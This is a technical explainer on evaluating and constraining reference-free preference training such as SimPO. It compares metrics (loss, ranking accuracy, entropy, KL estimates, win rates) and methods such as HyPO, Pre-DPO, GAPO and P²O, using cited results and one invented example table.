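A falling loss shows little more than that the optimiser is working, and loss values aren't comparable between settings. For a pair whose two responses have the same average log-probability, SimPO's loss is 0.69 at $\gamma = 0$ and 1.78 at $\gamma = 1.6$, even though the policy is the same.

The loss can fall whether a model is improving or getting worse. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) trained coding models by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher's token probabilities. One student, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, began to repeat itself severely while its loss kept falling overall. Training with the same loss improved a smaller Qwen student on three coding benchmarks, and the loss fell in that run too.

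The loss compared the two models only on the student's $K$ most probable tokens at each position. With $p$ for the student's probabilities, $q$ for the teacher's and $Z$ for the total probability that the student gives those $K$ tokens, it was

$$\ell = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{v \in \text{top } K} p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Training treats the $Z$ in front as a constant, so the gradient contains an extra term, $\nabla \log Z$, which doesn't depend on the teacher. This term would vanish if the sum covered the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities would add up to 1. With only $K$ tokens, training can lower the loss by moving probability to tokens outside the sum, where the teacher's scores have no influence. He and colleagues offer this as a possible cause of the collapse. Distillation has no preference pairs, so the case isn't direct evidence about SimPO. But a preference loss has a similar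 gap, since it scores only two responses per prompt.

### Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On held-out pairs, it measures whether the ordering the policy learned generalizes beyond its training data.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't mean a model is bad. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one of these datasets, the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token.

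High held-out ranking accuracy also doesn't mean that a model is good. In Meng and colleagues' margin sweep on Mistral-Base, accuracy kept rising with $\gamma$ while the win rate rose and then fell. SimPO's reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability, so this result can't come from a mismatch between the reward and the policy's own ranking. Elsewhere, Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's quality partly to its more accurate ranking, but the sweep supports that only up to the margin where the win rate peaked.

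Chen and colleagues saw the same reversal within a single run. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each checkpoint. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The held-out loss was still falling at that point, so stopping at its minimum would have been too late. They suggest that widening the margin too far harms the model's ability to write text, which it acquired mostly in pre-training.

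They also multiplied the reference model's margin in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 removes the reference model and gives the uniform-reference loss described earlier. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the factor was large, so ranking accuracy may be least reliable in reference-free training, although the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

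Developers still use ranking accuracy because it takes little compute. *AMaPO* (2025) calls win rate resource-intensive and ill-suited to tracking training, and cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. However, Chen and colleagues' plots show how far the weights moved, which is only loosely related to KL divergence, so a developer can't get a safe KL limit from them.

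Work by two members of the same team explains why fixed pairs are a weak basis for judging quality. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that a model may hardly ever write the responses in those pairs. Win rate instead weights each response by how often the model produces it:

$$W(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

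"Preference Learning Made Easy: Everything Should Be Understood Through Win Rate" proves that, apart from rescaling the preference probabilities, win rate is the only measure that respects both people's preferences and the frequency of each response. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by win rate for DPO and similar methods. But the proof covers only the prompts included in the average, so a win rate on chat prompts can't show a loss of mathematical ability.

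Measuring accuracy relative to the reference model doesn't solve the problem either. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that this accuracy can improve while both responses lose probability.

### Log-probability, entropy and repetition

The average log-probability of held-out chosen responses can be used to detect likelihood displacement, which ranking accuracy doesn't detect. This displacement isn't always harmful. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models. The best answers came from checkpoints where the chosen responses had middling log-probabilities,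 not from those with the highest log-probabilities or the widest margins.

Models that gave the chosen responses higher log-probabilities also answered factual questions better. A fall in this log-probability may therefore be a sign of lost factual recall while chat quality is still improving.

To find out when the fall becomes harmful, Shi and colleagues looked at the ten most probable next tokens. With $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ for their probabilities, they tracked two quantities:

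$$H_{10} = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad M_{10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i$$

The entropy $H_{10}$ over the ten most likely next tokens is 0 when one token is certain and 3.3 bits when all ten are equally likely. $M_{10}$ is the probability that the next token is one of these ten. With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose as probability spread from the tokens of the chosen responses to plausible alternatives. It then fell, which Shi and colleagues attribute to other tokens becoming more likely than those of the chosen responses. Entropy often began to fall around the time win probability peaked. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising and $M_{10}$ fell, so the model chose unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer.

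A developer should therefore watch both quantities for a change of direction, which matters more than their level. GLM-4.5-Air's entropy also rose and then fell as repetition set in, under a very different loss. A turning point is visible only after the model has passed it, so a developer can act on it only by returning to an earlier saved checkpoint. Shi and colleagues measured every 50 steps. Their losses all included a reference model in some form, and their learning rates were 5 to 10 times the highest that Meng and colleagues used, so reference-free runs at lower learning rates may behave differently.

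Low entropy is not evidence that an answer is correct. Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found 10 to 35 times as many confident factual errors after tuning. A method that flags answers when repeated samples disagree also stopped working after tuning. Given one right and one wrong answer, it rated the wrong one as less certain 78% of the time in base models but only 51% in tuned ones, which is almost chance. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so preference training accounts for only part of the change.

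Length and repetition are easy to measure and reveal the most obvious failures, such as the repetitive text SimPO produced without length normalisation. But counting repeated phrases doesn't detect text that has become too varied. In the DPO and IPO runs, the variety of phrases across answers kept growing after quality had peaked, because the text now included irrelevant or nonsensical words. Checking length can also miss a loss of ability, since SimPO barely changed the length of Llama-3-Instruct's answers but made the model worse at mathematics.

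### Two estimates of KL divergence

Reference-free training doesn't prevent developers from measuring drift from the starting model. They need its probabilities only when they test a checkpoint, so they can load it separately and keep the memory savings during training. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model. The estimator for the reverse KL uses $N$ fresh samples from the policy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)\big], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

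The other estimate uses responses from a fixed dataset and reverses the subtraction:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_0(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big], \qquad y_i \text{ from the dataset}$$

The average drop in the log-probability of held-out responses, from the starting model to the trained model, estimates the forward KL divergence only if the responses are unfiltered samples from the starting model. Chosen responses don't qualify even when the starting model wrote them, because a labeler or reward model picked them for their quality. If training makes them more probable on average, the estimate is negative, though a true KL divergence can't be.

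The two estimates can differ enormously. Return to the policy that writes gibberish one time in ten, for which dataset responses give an estimate of only about 0.1 nats. If the gibberish is always the same string, with a log-probability of −200 nats under the starting model, the reverse KL is

$$0.9 \log 0.9 + 0.1\,(\log 0.1 + 200) \approx 19.7 \text{ nats}$$

A small sample can miss the gibberish. In a sample of twenty responses, all would be normal 12% of the time, and the estimate would then be slightly negative.

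When the policy loses variety, the forward KL is instead the larger of the two. In the small example, where the policy almost always answers B, it is far larger than the reverse KL. Samples from this policy hardly ever include A or C, so they give little information about how unlikely those responses have become.

A developer can estimate the forward KL properly by sampling responses from the starting model once, saving their log-probabilities, and rescoring the same responses at each checkpoint. Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between forgetting and forward KL measured only on the new task's prompts, so this check needs no data from older tasks. Because the link is loose in language models, the check doesn't replace ability tests.

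Dividing either estimate by the number of tokens helps when answers change length. Otherwise, a 50% increase in length raises the divergence by about 50% even if the drift per token stays the same.

### Win rates and their judges

Win rate is the most direct measure of chat quality, but it depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues call human judgment the gold standard, but note that it is costly and varies with the pool of workers. Language models are cheaper judges but have their own biases, and several studies have found that many of them fail to notice when an answer violates the instructions. The judge on AlpacaEval 2 also wrote the competing answers, so any bias towards its own style affects every score. If a reward model labelled the training pairs, a developer should use a different judge, because the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

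*MixDPO* (2026) adds that win rates depend on how the text is generated as well as on the judge. It therefore also reports the policy's average margin on held-out human-labelled pairs, which is the same each time it is computed. But a repeatable margin doesn't necessarily measure quality, and Shi and colleagues found that very wide margins accompanied worse answers.

### How forgetting in the released Llama 3 models came to light

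Win rates can also rise while other abilities decline. Meng and colleagues judged their models mainly on three chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Their SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved clearly on the first two and barely changed on the third, so the main evaluation did not detect the decline. Users reported it after the release, and their reports prompted the learning-rate sweep described earlier.

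In a July 2024 appendix, the team had already noted that the relabelled SimPO model did worse on GSM8K, a mathematics test, where it lost 13 points. But its average over six ability tests rose from 66.9% to 67.7%, because gains elsewhere, including 12 points on TruthfulQA, outweighed that loss. Its MMLU score, measured with worked examples, hardly changed. In the September sweep, the team found the larger MMLU drop that appears without those examples.

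A developer who wants to catch such losses should set a separate limit for each test and run important tests both with and without worked examples. The tests should also include abilities the preference data doesn't cover. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use for common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following, understanding of pronouns and coding. A chat model would also need a mathematics test, because that ability has often suffered.

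### Choosing a checkpoint

A simple procedure is to decide before training how large a loss on each ability test is acceptable, and then to pick the checkpoint with the best win rate among those within the limits. The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model with SimPO for 480 steps, saves a checkpoint every 80 steps and allows a loss of at most 2 points in mathematics and 1 point in general knowledge:

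| Step | Pairs ranked correctly | KL on own samples (nats) | Win rate against starting model | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 76.0 | 62.0 |
| 80 | 53% | 1 | 54% | 76.2 | 62.1 |
| 160 | 57% | 4 | 59% | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| 240 | 61% | 8 | 63% | 74.8 | 61.7 |
| 320 | 65% | 14 | 66% | 72.9 | 61.2 |
| 400 | 68% | 19 | 67% | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| 480 | 69% | 21 | 65% | 68.1 | 59.4 |

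The limits are 74.0 in mathematics and 61.0 in general knowledge, so only the checkpoints at steps 80, 160 and 240 qualify, and step 240 has the best win rate of the three. Choosing by ranking accuracy alone would select step 480, and choosing by win rate alone would select step 400, with a loss of 6.5 points in mathematics. Fixing the limits in advance matters because the win rate at step 320 is 3 points higher than at step 240, which makes it tempting to relax the limits afterwards.

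Step 240 may exceed the limit, however. Suppose the mathematics test has 1,300 questions, and that between the start and step 240 the model lost 60 correct answers and gained 44. The net loss is 16 questions, or 1.2 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{60+44}/1300$, or 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of about 2.8 points, which is over the limit. At step 160, with 55 answers lost and 50 gained, it extends to only 1.9 points. A cautious developer would therefore choose step 160 and accept a win rate 4 points lower, or test step 240 on more questions.

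Win rates are noisy too. Meng and colleagues report uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 37.9% for their DPO version of Llama-3-Instruct and 40.5% for their SimPO version, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the 2.6-point difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so it is weak evidence that the SimPO model is better. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this noise. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Meng and colleagues found that it separated the methods poorly.

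Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score adds a further error. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 1.4 points, the best score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. The same bias arises when a developer tunes $\beta$, $\gamma$ or the learning rate on a benchmark and then reports the best score on that benchmark. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and a separate set, unused until the end, to report the result.

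These error estimates account for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in training, such as the order of the preference pairs. Chen and colleagues trained each of their three models with three random seeds for this reason. Repeating the chosen settings with a second seed takes another full training run, but it can show whether a checkpoint passed the ability tests by luck.

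## Adding a restraint back to the loss

Sometimes no checkpoint passes every test, because the mathematics score has already fallen below its limit by the time the win rate is good enough. The easiest next step is to lower the learning rate. If that isn't enough, developers can change the loss, either by adding a term that limits drift or by bringing back some form of reference.

### An SFT term

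The simplest addition to SimPO is an SFT term on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big) - \lambda\, a_w$$

In an earlier example with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the average log-probabilities of a pair fell from −1.0 and −1.2 to −5 and −7, and the SimPO loss fell from 1.04 to 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss rises from 2.04 to 5.05 for the same change, so it no longer rewards making both responses improbable.

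The gradient shows how the term protects the chosen response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $a_w$ and $a_l$, and let $s$ be SimPO's gradient weight. One small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair changes $a_w$ in proportion to

$$(\beta s + \lambda)\,\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \beta s\,\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

Without the SFT term, the chosen response loses probability whenever $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, which can happen when the two responses are similar. With the SFT term, it loses probability only when the inner product exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ multiplied by $1 + \lambda/(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the gradient weight. For $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 2 at $s = 0.5$ and 6 at $s = 0.1$, so the protection grows as the gradient weight falls. Updates from other pairs can still lower the chosen response's probability.

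The SFT term pulls the policy towards the chosen responses rather than the starting model, so it can cause drift if a different model wrote those responses.

SimPO's developers tested the term on Llama-3-Instruct, using the stronger preference labels and giving GSM8K with five worked examples:

| Model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | 55.7 | 53.7 |
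| SimPO with SFT term | 64.1 | 41.4 |

Adding the term recovered about two-thirds of the lost math performance but removed 44% of the gain in conversation. Halving the learning rate looks like a better tradeoff. In the earlier sweep, it kept the AlpacaEval 2 score at 44.6 and lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.5 points, although that GSM8K test had no worked examples.

Yuan and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO on Llama-3-Base and tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5. A value of 0.03 worked best for chat, raising the length-controlled win rate from 24.3 to 26.1 and leaving the raw win rate at 21.9. A weight that small gives little protection. If the averages fell to −5 and −7 as in the example above, the combined loss would still drop from about 0.72 to 0.15. Developers who want the term to protect abilities therefore shouldn't choose $\lambda$ by chat scores alone.

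### HyPO: a reference for some pairs

HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), which Yuan and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the reference model only where it agrees with the label:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - \max\{m_{\mathrm{ref}},\, 0\})\big)$$

When the reference model ranks a pair correctly, HyPO's loss is the same as DPO's. When it ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO replaces the reference margin with zero, which avoids premature satisfaction. On the two earlier example pairs, with reference margins of +12 and −12 nats, HyPO starts with weights of 0.50 and 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$. To bring each weight down to 0.1, training must raise the policy's margin by 22 nats on the first pair and 34 on the second.

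Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of this change by training Llama-3-Base with DPO and HyPO on the same data with the same settings. HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. Training took about seven hours with either loss. HyPO's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8, above DPO's 24.3 but below SimPO's 30.7.

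Their main results come from a stronger version. It uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and adds 10 nats to every pair's target margin. The table gives its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, along with GSM8K scores:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: HyPO | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: SimPO | GSM8K: HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
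| Mistral-Base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

HyPO had the best chat score every time, but much of its lead came from using a SimPO-trained model as the reference. With a copy of the starting model as the reference and the extra 10 nats, it scored 29.3 on Llama-3-Base, slightly below SimPO. The full version needs a SimPO run first, and its loss no longer compares the model being trained with the starting model.

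HyPO also failed to preserve performance in mathematics. Its GSM8K score was below the starting model's in all four cases and below SimPO's in three. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' statement that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task they tested.

Setting negative margins to zero also brings back some of the length bias that DPO's reference cancels. In the earlier example with a margin of −100 nats, HyPO would push the policy to close the whole gap. The results on Mistral-Instruct fit this concern. HyPO's raw win rate was 47.9%, 9 points above its length-controlled rate, while SimPO's two rates differed by less than 2 points. Yuan and colleagues add that HyPO can amplify a wrong label when the reference model ranked the two responses correctly.

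### Pre-DPO: a trained model as the guide

Pre-DPO, which Pan and colleagues proposed in April 2025, trains twice on the same pairs. The first run uses SimPO or DPO. The second goes back to the starting model and trains it with DPO, using the result of the first run as the reference. If $m_{\mathrm{guide}}$ is that model's margin on a pair, the gradient weight in the second run is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{guide}} - m_\theta)\big)$$

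At $\beta = 0.05$, a pair whose margin rose by 40 nats in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.88, while a pair whose margin fell by 10 nats starts with 0.38. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs the model has already learned and less to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data.

This reference doesn't keep the policy near the starting model. The weight is still 0.5 when the policy's margin equals the guide's, and it falls to 0.1 only when the policy's margin is 44 nats larger, so the policy can end up further from the starting model than the guide did.

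Pre-DPO improved on SimPO in all four of Pan and colleagues' comparisons:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: Pre-DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 13.1 | 18.1 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 33.8 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 34.7 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 51.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 64.5 |

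The average gain on AlpacaEval 2, with length control, was 2.9 points. Since Pre-DPO needs two training runs, some of this could come from extra training. Extra training doesn't explain the gain for DPO on the two Llama models, where Pre-DPO with a DPO-trained guide scored 12.5 and 39.3, compared with 11.0 and 35.2 for the two-epoch DPO runs described earlier. Pan and colleagues didn't make this comparison for SimPO. In a separate experiment by Cho and colleagues on Mistral-Instruct, a second epoch of SimPO added only 0.9 points, so extra training probably isn't the whole explanation.

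Pan and colleagues claim that SimPO needs stricter conditions to prevent forgetting, citing the original SimPO paper as their evidence. Yuan and colleagues' GSM8K scores weakly support the claim, since SimPO scored 1.8 to 4.3 points below DPO on three of four models, but 3.5 points above it on Mistral-Base. A proper test would train models with each loss at several learning rates and compare how quickly they lose mathematical ability, which neither team did.

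### Moving references

Some methods update the reference during training so that it stays close to the policy. This can limit how far the policy moves between updates, but it lets drift accumulate.

Suppose a developer optimises the RLHF objective in several rounds with the same reward. If the reference is always the starting model $\pi_0$, the optimum is the same in every round. If each round's result becomes the next round's reference, the optimum after $k$ rounds is

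$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{k r/\beta}$$

A single round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$ would produce the same policy. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of B is 0.54 after one round, 0.76 after two and 0.9999 after ten, even though no round moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats from that round's reference.

In DPO, copying the policy into the reference resets every pair's gradient weight to 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 after its margin has grown by 22 nats, but after a reset the margin can grow by another 22 nats before the weight is that low again. If the reference were updated at every step, the weight would always be 0.5, and the loss would restrain the policy less than SimPO, whose weight shrinks as the margin widens.

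TR-DPO (Trust-Region DPO) updates its reference model during training. Pan and colleagues note that these updates can weaken the reference's restraint, and that frequent updates make the weights of different pairs more alike. TR-DPO still did well on chat in tests by Yuan and colleagues, where its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 1.4 to 7.5 points above DPO's on four models. It beat SimPO on the two Llama models and trailed it on the two Mistral models. These scores measure quality, not drift, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test TR-DPO on mathematics.

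### GAPO's local anchor

GAPO, the method by Cho and colleagues described earlier, has an even more local reference point. Its shifted weights lie a small distance $\rho$ from the current ones:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\,\text{(average margin of the batch)}$$

To a first approximation, the drop $\Gamma_i$ in a pair's margin, which determines the size of its update, is

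$$\Gamma_i \approx \rho\,\Big\langle \nabla_\theta M_i,\; \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} \Big\rangle$$

The margin $M_i$ enters only through its gradient, so a pair can keep a large weight long after the policy has learned to rank it correctly, whereas SimPO's weight would have shrunk.

The drop can also be used to choose data for SimPO. Cho and colleagues computed it once on the starting model, then trained SimPO on the 30% of pairs with the smallest drops. KL divergence from the starting model was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for a random 30%. The model also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (13.8 against 12.8) and GSM8K (56.2 against 54.3). With 70% of the pairs, the gap in divergence was smaller (0.239 against 0.309). Cho and colleagues measured divergence on preference pairs, so their estimates could miss drift in text that the policy generates but the pairs don't contain.

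GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO. On two B200 GPUs, training a Mistral 7B model for one epoch took 3 hours with GAPO, 1.5 with SimPO and about 2.3 with each of two losses that use a reference model. Because GAPO's anchor is slower than an ordinary reference model, any advantage has to come from quality. Over three random seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO averaged 31.4, and GAPO scored higher with every seed.

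Much of that gain may not depend on reweighting pairs. Cho and colleagues also trained SimPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights to find flatter regions of the loss. This raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.1 to 34.9 and its GSM8K score from 36.6 to 38.6, compared with 35.7 and 40.3 for GAPO.

### Clipped ratios and KL penalties

PPO limits each update by comparing the policy with a recent snapshot of itself. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, bring this idea into a DPO-style loss called P²O. Let $h_w = \beta\Delta_w$ and $h_l = \beta\Delta_l$ be DPO's implied rewards, and let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ be the ratios of each response's current probability to its probability under the snapshot. The loss is

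$$\ell_{\mathrm{P^2O}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min\{\rho_w h_w - \rho_l h_l,\;\; \bar\rho_w h_w - \bar\rho_l h_l\}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.85 to 1.15. P²O takes three steps on each batch and then makes a new snapshot. The frozen reference model stays in both terms, so this adds a restraint to DPO without replacing the reference.

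Even perfect clipping would limit only how much the model changes in each batch, so the changes could still accumulate. A ratio of 1.15 corresponds to a rise of 0.14 nats in a response's log-probability, and over 480 batches such rises could add up to 67 nats. Only the reference model and the KL penalty counteract this accumulated drift.

Clipping doesn't strictly limit how fast the policy changes under this loss either. In PPO, the clipped ratio multiplies a constant, so the gradient vanishes once the ratio leaves the clipping range. In P²O, the clipped ratio multiplies $h_w$ or $h_l$, which also change with the policy, so some gradient remains. Treating $h_w$ and $h_l$ as constants wouldn't fix this, because both start at zero and training would never begin.

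Clipping does not always limit drift. With GPT-2, removing it raised KL divergence from about 0.8 to 61, but divergence also exceeded 60 with clipping when Liu and colleagues took five steps per batch instead of three. At three steps, P²O's divergence per token was 0.87, lower than DPO's 1.13 but no lower than IPO's.

The tests were very small, with 400 training pairs, 100 evaluation pairs and models of at most a billion parameters. On one dataset, DPO had higher ranking accuracy than P²O, by 77% to 63% with a 355-million-parameter model and by 80% to 73% with the largest model. These results contradict the paper's claim that P²O and a related method, PKTO, took the top two places in every comparison of ranking accuracy.

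A KL penalty can also be phased out during training. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains on fresh responses from the policy and reduces the penalty's weight to zero by the end. Its loss keeps DPO's reference model throughout, so the results don't show whether a temporary penalty would be enough for a reference-free loss.

Developers who add a penalty on fresh samples need to be careful with its gradient. Averaging $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the samples estimates the KL divergence correctly. But if the code simply differentiates that average, the expected gradient is zero, because

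$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The correct gradient multiplies each response's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by its log-ratio, which makes responses less probable if they have gained too much since the start.

### What ordinary DPO costs by comparison

The methods above differ in what they compare the policy with and in how much work they add to SimPO:

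| Method | What it compares the policy with | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO with SFT term | Nothing | Almost none |
| DPO, or HyPO without a trained reference | Starting model | One pass over the data |
| Pre-DPO | Result of an earlier run | A second training run |
| TR-DPO | Changing reference | New reference probabilities after each update |
| GAPO | Nearby weights | About twice the time per step |
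| P²O | Recent snapshot and starting model | Reference and snapshot probabilities, three steps per batch |

The stored reference log-probabilities for UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs would take up only about half a megabyte. Storing them saves computing time when a developer tries several settings, but not in a single one-epoch run, because the reference model still has to score each response once. If the whole time difference in Cho and colleagues' runs came from the reference model, ten DPO-style runs would take about 16 hours with stored probabilities and 23 without, compared with 15 for SimPO.

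SimPO's remaining advantage would then have to be quality, but comparisons with DPO disagree. Yuan and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 across the four models in the table above. Pan and colleagues searched more settings, and SimPO and DPO each won twice. On Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues found SimPO ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 52.1 to 50.4, but behind on Arena-Hard, 33.9 to 35.5.

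Scores can vary more between teams than between losses. DPO on Mistral-Base scored 22.6 in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 15.1 in the original SimPO experiments. That 7.5-point gap is larger than any lead SimPO had over DPO in either set of tests.

DPO can also be combined with some of SimPO's features while keeping its reference model. One such feature, length normalisation, helped one of the two Mistral models. Leaving out the reference model saves the most computation when training keeps generating new responses, because the reference model would have to score each new response during training and stored probabilities could not be used.
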